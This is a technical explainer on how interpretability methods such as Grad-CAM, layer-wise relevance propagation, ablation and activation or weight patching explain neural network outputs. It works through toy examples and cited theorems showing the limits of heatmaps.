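# Can perturbing a neural network's weights reveal how it reached a strange output?

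## Background: networks, heatmaps and interventions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets by trial and correction on examples. Nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, so when it gives a strange answer there is no line of code to inspect. The field that tries to explain such answers is called explainable AI or interpretability. Some methods draw a heatmap, a picture that gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two of the best-known heatmap methods. Other methods use interventions, in which a researcher changes a weight or an intermediate value inside the network and records what happens to the answer.

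An image classifier can correctly label a photograph "horse" while the heatmap is bright over a copyright watermark in the corner and dark over the animal. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a real classifier that recognised horses by such a watermark, which the organisers and participants of an image-recognition challenge had overlooked for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the name "Clever Hans" for such models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the questioner's body language. In other cases the label is wrong, and the heatmap for it is bright over something with no obvious bearing on that label.

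In a picture like that, the network may be relying on the watermark, or it may be relying on the horse while the heatmap method puts the brightness in the wrong place. Nobody can tell which from the picture alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found it hard to separate a model's errors from the errors of the method that explains it, and every empirical test they could think of had the same problem. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls the distinction impossible to make. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable, because a network might rely on the watermark while a faulty method highlights the horse. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not it looks sensible.

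An easy way to check whether a watermark affected the classifier's output is to paint it out and run the classifier again. This works when the suspected cause is a single visible object with clean edges, but less well for a texture or a colour cast. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop simply because the edited image is unlike anything in the training data. Even a clear result doesn't show which part of the network responded to the watermark, or how.

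### Weights, activations and gradients

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes the values from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. For a unit k that receives values aⱼ from the units j below it:

aₖ = ReLU(Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ)

The weight wⱼₖ sets how strongly unit j affects unit k, and the bias bₖ is a constant that shifts the total. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, aₖ, is the unit's activation. After training, the weights and biases are the same for every input, but the activations vary. The top layer has one unit for each possible label, and its raw scores are called logits. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

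Many image classifiers use convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image (or the layer below) and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This produces a grid of activations called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a convolution is still a matrix multiplication, so the formula above covers it. The difference is that all positions share one set of weights. Language models mostly use transformers, which process text as a sequence of word-like pieces called tokens. A transformer's main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks of more ordinary units called MLPs. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which feeds the later layers.

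Neural networks have too many weights for anyone to simply read them. VGG-16, a classifier used in many heatmap studies, has 16 layers and 138 million weights, and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one small image, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes very slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient of a logit with respect to every pixel, activation and weight. Training uses the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer.

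A network small enough to work by hand makes the rest easier to follow. Let x₁ = 2 measure how horse-like the shapes in a photograph are, and x₂ = 1 how strong the watermark is. There are two hidden units and one "horse" logit:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(3x₂) = 3

y = h₁ + 2h₂ = 7

The gradient of y is 1 with respect to x₁ and 5 with respect to x₂ (−1 through h₁ and 6 through h₂). The network was built as a classifier with a watermark problem.

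### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) start from the last convolutional layer, reasoning that its feature maps identify object parts and still keep their positions. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a label and compute the gradient of its logit y with respect to every activation in every feature map Aₖ.
2. Average that gradient over all Z positions of each map, which gives one importance number per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j).
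3. Multiply each map by its importance number and add the maps together, position by position: Σₖ αₖAₖ(i,j).
4. Apply ReLU, so that only positions with a positive total survive, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

For VGG-16, the Grad-CAM map is 14 by 14 cells before enlargement. Each cell covers a 16-pixel-wide square of a 224-pixel image, so published Grad-CAM heatmaps look smooth only because of interpolation between coarse blocks.

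To test how faithfully Grad-CAM reflects the network, Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with occlusion, a slower method that masks one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the score. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 to 0.220 for three earlier methods. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the earlier methods, which is true on this measure, although a correlation of 0.254 is still weak.

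In another test, they altered an image of a cat and a dog so slightly that a person would not notice, and VGG-16 then labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still landed on the cat and the dog. The paper presents this as robustness, but it is a little worrying for someone who wants to know why the network answered "airliner", because these two maps hardly changed when the output changed completely.

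### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP uses more of the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and hand it down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The starting value is usually the logit of the label the network gave, although for a wrong answer a researcher can start from the correct label instead. Each unit then splits its relevance among the units below, in proportion to what each of them added to its total:

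Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₗ aₗwₗₖ ] Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance already known for unit k in the upper layer, the fraction is unit j's share of the total input to k, and the outer sum adds the relevance j receives from all the units in that layer. Apart from what the biases absorb, the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the logit.

In the toy network, the logit of 7 splits into 1 for h₁ and 6 for h₂. All of h₂'s 6 goes to the watermark. The 1 for h₁ splits into the inputs h₁ received, which were +2 from the horse shape and −1 from the watermark. The final scores are 2 for the shape and 6 − 1 = 5 for the watermark.

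This basic rule has a weakness. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become enormous. One remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator. Another is to pass on positive contributions only, a setting that the LRP literature writes as α = 1, β = 0:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σₗ (aₗwₗₖ)⁺ ] Rₖ

The raised plus sign means "this number if it is positive, otherwise zero". In the toy network, the watermark's −1 becomes zero, the shape receives all of h₁'s relevance, and the scores become 1 and 6. They still add up to 7, so both heatmaps obey the conservation rule, even though they differ for the same network and input. In practice, Samek and colleagues use the small-constant rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers below.

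### Why both methods are local and heuristic

"Local" has two senses here. A heatmap is local because it explains the classifier's output for one photograph, not its general behaviour. A gradient is also local in that it describes the network only very close to the input. In the toy network, raising the watermark from 1 to 3 switches off the unit h₁, and the gradient with respect to the horse shape falls from 1 to 0. This change can't be predicted from the gradient at the original input alone.

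Grad-CAM's importance numbers are averaged gradients. Wang and colleagues report that the small-constant version of LRP also equals the gradient multiplied by the input, up to a scaling factor and ignoring numerical stability. In the toy network, which has no biases, the basic rule gives exactly the gradient times the input, with 2 × 1 = 2 for the shape and 1 × 5 = 5 for the watermark. The positive-only rule does not, since its values of 1 and 6 are not the gradient times any natural quantity.

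The methods are heuristic because the problem they address has no unique answer. Wang and colleagues point out that there are as many unknown scores as pixels, but only one constraint, that the scores add up to the prediction. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, so procedures that give different results can all qualify. They include a deliberately bad example, which shares out relevance according to absolute size. It conserves relevance perfectly but makes every pixel count as evidence for the same side.

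Grad-CAM has its own arbitrary steps. One is averaging the gradient over each feature map. If the gradient is +1 across the left half of a map and −1 across the right half, the average is zero and the map contributes nothing to the heatmap, although the logit is sensitive to it everywhere.

Samek and colleagues dispute the word "heuristic" for LRP. They show that many of its rules can be derived by applying a Taylor expansion separately at each unit, which approximates the unit's function near a reference point. This is a real answer to the charge that the rules are arbitrary formulas, but one must still choose the reference points, which yield different rules, and the advice on which rule to use in which layer rests partly on what gives clean pictures. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the view that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and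 that a heatmap can be interpreted only alongside them. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three different questions

"Why did the network say that?" can mean at least three things. First, it can mean "Which part of the input mattered?" For the horse photograph, the answer might be the bottom left corner. Heatmaps address this question, though imperfectly. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the credit a method assigns to a feature from the causal effect of changing that feature, and say that most attribution methods compute only the credit.

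One can also ask which component of the network mattered, and an answer would name a filter, a layer or an attention head. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey this work and give its basic measurement, the indirect effect. Run the network normally and record some output measure m, such as a logit. Run it again on the same input with component z forced to a different value, and subtract:

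indirect effect = m(z at its normal value) − m(z forced to the new value)

The hardest of the three is what the network computed. We can know that a certain filter mattered without knowing whether it responds to watermarks, any printed text, or sharp edges in corners, or what later layers do with its signal. A good answer would be something like a rule, for example "printed text in a corner adds to the horse logit whether or not there is an animal", and it would predict the output on photographs nobody has tried yet. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on a concept of toxicity or merely on the mention of a demographic group. The output is the same in both cases, but only a refusal based on toxicity would generalise safely.

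Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, draws a similar distinction in vision research. Heatmaps show where in the image the evidence lies but not what the model found there. In tests with users, they were enough to expose biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones. The watermark is a very simple case. Anyone who sees a bright patch over a line of text can guess what the model found there, so the step from "where" to "what" is mostly the observer's guess.

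### Changing activations

The formula for the indirect effect does not specify the component's new value. Methods of ablating (removing) a component differ only in how they choose that value.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is the simplest, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary point, and it may be far from any value the component normally takes.
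- Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over some reference set. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, for instance, average over 256 images when they remove blocks from an image classifier.
- Resample ablation inserts the value that the same component took on another input, drawn at random. Researchers repeat this over many draws and average the results.

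*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts an average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of many activations. The two methods give different results when, for example, a component's activation *a* is 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half, and the next unit computes ReLU(*a* − 1). The mean activation is 1, so mean ablation gives an output of 0. Resampling gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 0.5.

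Both delete what varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant. If every reference photograph carries a watermark, neither will remove the network's response to watermarks.

A researcher can also add noise (random numbers) to an activation or to the input and see how far the output moves. Kousar and Zia use a more careful version as a control. They take the change that mean ablation makes, shuffle it across the channels and apply the shuffled change instead. This separates the effect of losing a block's content from the effect of a change of the same size.

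Activation patching is the most targeted of these techniques. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The two prompts share their grammar and topic, so the patch doesn't disturb what the component does with those, whereas a zero ablation would disturb everything the component does. For the horse photograph, the equivalent pair would be the same picture with and without the watermark.

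Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one, known as denoising, shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, known as noising, shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple case to show that the two methods can identify different activations. If a behaviour requires both activations A and B, restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, but breaking A alone stops it. If either activation is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but breaking A alone doesn't stop it.

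### Changing weights

Researchers can apply the same operations to weights. They can set weights to zero, scale them, add random noise or nudge them along a gradient, and then run the altered network on any number of inputs.

Weights can also be copied, but the source has to be another model. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a base language model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model, keep the input fixed, and measure how much of the difference between the two models this removes. They base the measurement on an internal state associated with following the instruction, because single output words were too unstable.

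They work with weights because activations give incomplete evidence. A component can matter a great deal on a given run because it collects and amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights don't hold the skill. Activation patching would still flag it. So "which component mattered" can mean either where the signal passes or where training stored the ability, and these can be different places.

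### Estimating the effect from gradients

Exact tests need one run for each component and each input, which is slow when there are millions of units. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects faster. If a patch changes an activation a by an amount δ, the true effect on an output measure M is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is the gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass produce this estimate for every component at once. Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to weights by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient with respect to that weight, then adding up the results over the component.

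Both estimates assume that the network responds linearly between the old value and the new one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the main error in the activation version to nonlinearity downstream of the component, not in the component itself. Corrections based only on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse.

How much this matters depends on the model. In the language model GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error, which suggests that testing just those four exactly could correct most of it with little extra computation. The estimates were less reliable in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated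 and true effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The type of change with the largest positive estimated effect had a negative true effect.

### When a weight change and an activation change are the same

Zeroing a unit's activation has the same effect as zeroing all its outgoing weights. Unit j affects each unit k above it only through the product aⱼwⱼₖ, and setting either aⱼ or all of the weights wⱼₖ to zero makes every such product zero. The units above receive the same totals either way, so the output is the same for any input. In the toy network, removing h₂ by either method changes the logit from 7 to 1.

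The gradient estimates also agree. The gradient with respect to wⱼₖ is aⱼ times the gradient with respect to unit k's total, so the estimated effects of removing each of unit j's outgoing weights add up to exactly the estimate for removing aⱼ.

Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights is equivalent to zeroing its activation only if every route out of the unit passes through those weights. This fails if a skip connection carries the activation to later layers unweighted. Zeroing the incoming weights is not a substitute, because a unit with no inputs still outputs the ReLU of its bias. Zeroing a single outgoing weight removes one connection instead of all of them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains the equivalent for activations, where patching a unit amounts to patching every connection that leaves it, and patching one connection is more targeted.

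Editing weights can also reproduce mean ablation in an ordinary fully connected layer. Deleting unit j's outgoing weights and adding c·wⱼₖ to the bias of each unit k in the next layer has the same effect as holding j at a constant c. Weight edits cannot reproduce resample ablation or activation patching, because these methods insert a value from another run, and no fixed set of weights produces that value across all inputs.

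Adding d to the weight wⱼₖ shifts unit k's total by aⱼ·d. On any one input, an activation change of the same size has exactly the same effect. But the shift from the weight change varies with aⱼ from input to input, and is zero when aⱼ is zero. An experiment therefore needs many inputs, not a single photograph, to distinguish a weight change from a well-chosen activation change.

Weight changes and activation changes suit different problems. A filter's weights apply at every position in every image, so changing them can't switch the filter off in only one corner of one photograph. A researcher can do that with activations by zeroing the part of the feature map over the watermark, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the horse logit stays high. Changing the weights produces a new classifier, which the researcher can run on thousands of other photographs to find out what else depended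 on the same weights.

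## What theory says a heatmap can and cannot show

Many different networks can give the same output for the same photograph. A heatmap is useful to the extent that it narrows down which of them produced the output, and researchers can use proofs alone to study how well it does this. Two networks small enough to work through by hand show the main difficulty.

### Two networks with the same heatmap

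As before, x₁ stands for the horse shape and x₂ for the watermark. Network A has a single unit:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Network B has three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ − 2h₃

Network A adds up the evidence, so a watermark alone is enough to raise the "horse" score. Network B also adds up the evidence, but subtracts a penalty when one input exceeds the other by more than 0.5, so in effect a high score requires both a horse and a watermark.

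On a photograph with both, the input is (1, 1), h₂ and h₃ are zero, and both networks output 2. Both networks have the gradient (1, 1), so gradient times input gives the heatmap (1, 1). LRP gives the same heatmap. In B, h₂ and h₃ contribute nothing to the output, so LRP assigns the whole relevance of 2 to h₁ and then splits it evenly between the two inputs. No contribution is negative at this input, so the positive-only rule doesn't change the result.

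The networks come apart on photographs with only one of the two features:

| Input (horse shape, watermark) | A | B | B with h₃'s outgoing weight set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are the same function wherever x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 0.5, so any method that depends only on how the output behaves near (1, 1) must give them the same explanation. An investigator would want to know whether the watermark alone produces the label, but the answer differs between the two networks, so a better heatmap formula wouldn't reveal it.

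Ablation has the same problem. At (1, 1) the activations of h₂ and h₃ are already zero, so zeroing them, or their outgoing weights, has no effect. A researcher who tested only this photograph might conclude that B doesn't use these units. At (0, 1), zeroing the same outgoing weight from h₃ raises B's output from 0 to 1, which shows that h₃ suppresses the score when a watermark appears without a horse. Activation patching would reveal h₃'s effect at (1, 1), since copying in its value of 0.5 from the run on (0, 1) lowers the output from 2 to 1, but the researcher would already need to have thought of the second photograph.

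Deleting part of the input also distinguishes the two networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "leave-one-out" to mean the drop in output when one feature is removed. At (1, 1), leave-one-out gives each input a score of 1 in network A and 2 in network B. The scores differ because leave-one-out runs the networks at (0, 1) and (1, 0), well outside the region where they agree.

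### How much a local explanation rules out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. It starts with a set of candidate functions that represents what is known about the network in advance. The network's output on one input rules out some candidates, and an explanation of that output may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative only if the remaining functions are, as a group, less able to fit random labels (an ability called Rademacher complexity), so ruling out a few odd candidates isn't enough.

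The gradient at a point is uninformative by this definition if the candidates are all the differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. The proof takes a function that fits some set of random labels and changes it slightly around the explained point so that its gradient there has the required value. The changed function still fits all the labels, so learning the gradient doesn't reduce how well the remaining candidates can fit random labels.

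The gradient becomes informative if we know that the function's gradients are bounded and change slowly from place to place. It also becomes informative if the gradients are bounded and the explanation comes with a guarantee that it stays nearly the same within a stated distance. Networks A and B show why such a guarantee helps. Both have the gradient (1, 1) everywhere within about 0.35 of the point (1, 1), so a guarantee up to that distance fits both, but a guarantee up to a distance of 1 fits only network A.

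How much this matters in practice depends on what training produces. The set of all differentiable functions includes very jagged ones that no training run would find. Günther and colleagues also work with tabular data, not photographs. They point to earlier findings that networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the input tend to have more readable gradients, which would fit their theory. So a particular classifier's heatmap may still be informative, but the theorem shows that nobody can infer much from a gradient without knowing something else about the classifier, and that knowledge is usually missing for a large image network.

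### Methods that look beyond the neighbourhood

Some attribution methods use the network's behaviour far from the input. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline, such as a black image, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For each feature, SHAP measures how much the output changes when that feature is added to each subset of the other features, then takes a weighted average of these changes.

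Neither Integrated Gradients nor SHAP separates A from B at (1, 1) if the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients fails because x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the line from the baseline to the input. SHAP's failure is more surprising, because it also runs the networks at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where their outputs differ, but averaging removes the difference. In network A, adding the watermark raises the output by 1 whether or not there is a horse, so the average is 1. In network B, adding it raises the output by 0 without a horse and by 2 with one, so the average is again 1.

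Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this is a general weakness of methods with two properties that their designers usually advertise as strengths:

- *Completeness.* The scores of all the features add up to the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity.* If the network is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole network.

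SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the set of possible networks contains functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition when the chosen behaviour is also piecewise linear.

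Now suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the "horse" score rises as the watermark gets stronger, or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some decision rule to them. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting the second, each taken for the least favourable network. The theorem is that, for any decision rule,

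specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already meets this limit.

An example with one feature shows how the proof works. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness makes the feature's score equal the function's value at 1 minus its value at 0. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get a score of +1, but near the input f rises with x while g falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any local behaviour, some network has both.

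A guarantee for the least favourable network is a lot to ask, so the paper also considers less demanding cases. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, it proves that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. It also reports experiments on ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, checking the scores against the effect of changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

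The image result is less damaging than it sounds because the test treats each pixel as a feature and samples ten of them, while people who look at heatmaps care about whole regions. Changing a single pixel by a tenth of its range rarely matters.

The theorem does not cover every case. The usual methods correctly recover a linear network, and the gradient reliably answers questions about only very small changes to the input. One can also query the network repeatedly instead of reading scores. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels, with no false alarms and more than 90% sensitivity. That calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The result is still encouraging for interventions,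 because SHAP and Integrated Gradients remain unreliable even with a limit of this kind.

The theorem has limited bearing on Grad-CAM and LRP. Grad-CAM isn't complete, because its scores don't add up to the output. The basic LRP rule amounts to gradient times input, and its scores generally don't add up to the required total either once a network has biases. The theorem's general warning still applies to them. Knowing that scores add up to the output, a property LRP's developers built the method around, reveals little about what would happen if the input changed.

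In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different kind of limit, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. When features occur together in the data, as the horses and the watermark do, retraining can produce equally accurate networks that rely on different features. No ranking of the features can then reflect each network correctly, stay the same under retraining and put every feature in a definite order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They mistakenly describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

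This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about horses or loan applicants from an explanation of a model, but it matters less to someone investigating one particular classifier. If one network relies on the watermark and a retrained version relies on the horse, good explanations of the two should differ.

### Why the upper layers can drop out of an LRP heatmap

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proved that LRP's positive-only rule tends to capture less of the network's computation than a gradient does, even though LRP works through the network layer by layer.

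At each layer, LRP multiplies the relevance from above by a matrix of shares. The entry in row j and column k is the fraction of unit k's relevance that goes to unit j below. For a network with n layers, the relevance of the input is

R = Z₁Z₂…Zₙv

where v holds the starting relevance at the output. Under the positive-only rule, none of these matrices has a negative entry. The theorem is that the product of a long chain of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same column c. Multiplying it by any v gives a multiple of c. Researchers rescale a heatmap before displaying it, so the multiple disappears as well, and the picture is the same whichever label they asked about.

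Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix of shares, [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]. After one layer, the first entries of the two columns are 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2. After two layers, they are 0.52 and 0.48, a difference of 0.04. After five, they are 0.50016 and 0.49984, a difference of 0.00032. If the two units at the top stand for "cat" and "dog", the heatmap for either label is now an almost even split between the two inputs. This happens because each layer takes averages of the layer above, and with no negative numbers in the matrix, the results get closer together at every layer.

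The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. For non-negative columns, this means that every pair must have at least one unit where both are nonzero. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower, and a convolution with a one-pixel filter doesn't mix positions at all. Real networks also have a finite number of layers, so the proof establishes only a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure how strong it is in a given network.

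The effect is strong in practice. Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with skip connections, on 200 images. For each image, they drew one heatmap for the correct label and another for a random label, then compared the two with a similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. The methods the theorem covers and several related ones scored very close to 1, while other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one image in VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

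They then replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers and passed each set down the network. If the upper layers affect the heatmap, the two results should differ. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine similarity between the results reached at least 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. Allowing some negative relevance through, with the common setting α = 2, β = 1, did not prevent the convergence. Larger values sometimes did, but made the heatmaps noisy. When they randomised the weights themselves, the methods fell into the same groups.

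Two of the methods Sixt and colleagues tested did not converge. One of them, DeepLIFT, compares the run on the actual input with a run on a reference input, such as a blurred copy, and passes the differences down through the layers. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the rest, which is good evidence that the missing negative numbers cause the convergence.

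The other exception is the basic LRP rule. In ReLU networks it equals the gradient times the input, and gradients don't converge in this way. The basic rule therefore keeps the influence of the upper layers, but all it does beyond the gradient is multiply by the input. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an early overview of the field, credits LRP with avoiding the problems of gradients because it "does not rely on gradients", which can't be true of the basic rule. The positive-only rule does differ from the gradient, but it can lose the influence of the upper layers, including the final layer, which decides between the labels.

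This theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM either, because Grad-CAM uses the ordinary gradient. A separate theorem concerns the scores Grad-CAM gives to image regions that cannot affect the network's output.

### Mixed rules and other replies

LRP's defenders answer that people should use the mixture of rules described earlier, rather than one rule throughout. This mixture keeps the positive-only rule out of the fully connected layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of heatmaps in geoscience, reports that it has been suggested as best practice. Sarpong and Commey add that, in experiments, mixing rules produces more faithful heatmaps than any single rule does.

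However, the criticism does apply to published advice. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes mixed rules as working well for images, but gives the positive-only rule in every hidden layer as an alternative default, and that is the version the theorem covers.

Sixt and colleagues had already tested the mixture. It helps in VGG-16, where the heatmap now changes when the upper layers change, but only coarsely. The fully connected layers determine how much relevance each cell of the last convolutional grid receives, and the layers below fill in the details in much the same way whatever the label. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give the example of an 8 by 8 grid, where the upper layers can only brighten or dim 64 patches of an otherwise fixed picture.

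For the horse photograph, this is probably enough to move the brightness from the animal to the watermark, since they lie in different patches. It wouldn't show whether the network used the letters of the watermark or the line beneath them. In ResNet-50, the mixture didn't solve the problem even at the coarse level. That network averages over all positions just before its output, so every position starts with the same relevance, and its last convolutions work on a grid so small that they mix most of its positions together.

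Another reply comes from tests with known answers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) presents a benchmark of computer-generated scenes and questions about the objects in them, which can be used to check whether a heatmap picks out the relevant object. A later version of the paper reports that the positive-only rule did particularly well, and suggests that the convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

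Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the right answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, and with heatmaps for a different question. The highlighted region moved when they changed the question, but changing the answer had almost no visible effect. They attribute this to the network combining the question with the image features partway up, so that the question affects activations the heatmap depends on. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object while depending very little on the layers that choose the answer, and it would look the same if someone retrained the final layer to answer "sphere" for every cube.

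The defenders also appeal to theory. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives the positive-only rule from deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the Taylor expansion described earlier. Sixt and Landgraf show that this justification is weaker than it looks. If the reference points stay fixed as the input varies slightly, the procedure reduces to multiplying the gradient by the distance from a reference input. If the reference points can move with the input, they can be chosen to justify any heatmap.

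For the expansion to be valid, the reference point must also lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning a region where the network's gradient doesn't change. Sixt and Landgraf found that every rule they tried on a small random network broke this condition for some inputs. For one rule, only 38.7% of the reference points even had the same gradient as the input. A rule can work well without a derivation, but then the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

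### One function, several heatmaps

Networks A and B get the same heatmap even though they compute different functions. A heatmap can also change when the same function is built differently. Suppose a network has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and y = h₁ − h₂. For positive inputs, the x₂ terms cancel and the output is x₁. At (1, 1), the basic LRP rule gives the correct scores of 1 and 0. The positive-only rule ignores the negative contribution from h₂, sends all the relevance to h₁ and gives 0.5 to each input, although x₂ has no influence on the output. If the network were y = ReLU(x₁), which computes the same function on positive inputs, the positive-only rule would give 1 and 0.

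You et al. (2025) proved that AttnLRP, a recent version of LRP for transformers, has a similar defect. Transformers multiply activations together, and AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. A network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ gives x₃ a relevance of 12 and the other two inputs 6 each. A network that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives x₁ the 12 instead. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both networks, because setting any factor to zero makes the output zero.

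The same effect appeared in a small attention network trained on handwritten digits, where the two orders of multiplication produced scores that were not fully correlated. In the language model BERT, an older variant of LRP that doesn't pass relevance through the attention weights agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. But AttnLRP does better on another common test, which measures how the output changes as features are inserted or deleted in order of their scores, so the choice between the two versions depends on which benchmark one trusts.

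If the goal is to learn how a network computes its answer, two networks that compute it differently should perhaps get different explanations. But a reader could not work out from the scores 6, 6 and 12 that the network multiplied x₁ and x₂ first, because a heatmap scores inputs, not hidden units.

### A linear model is already difficult

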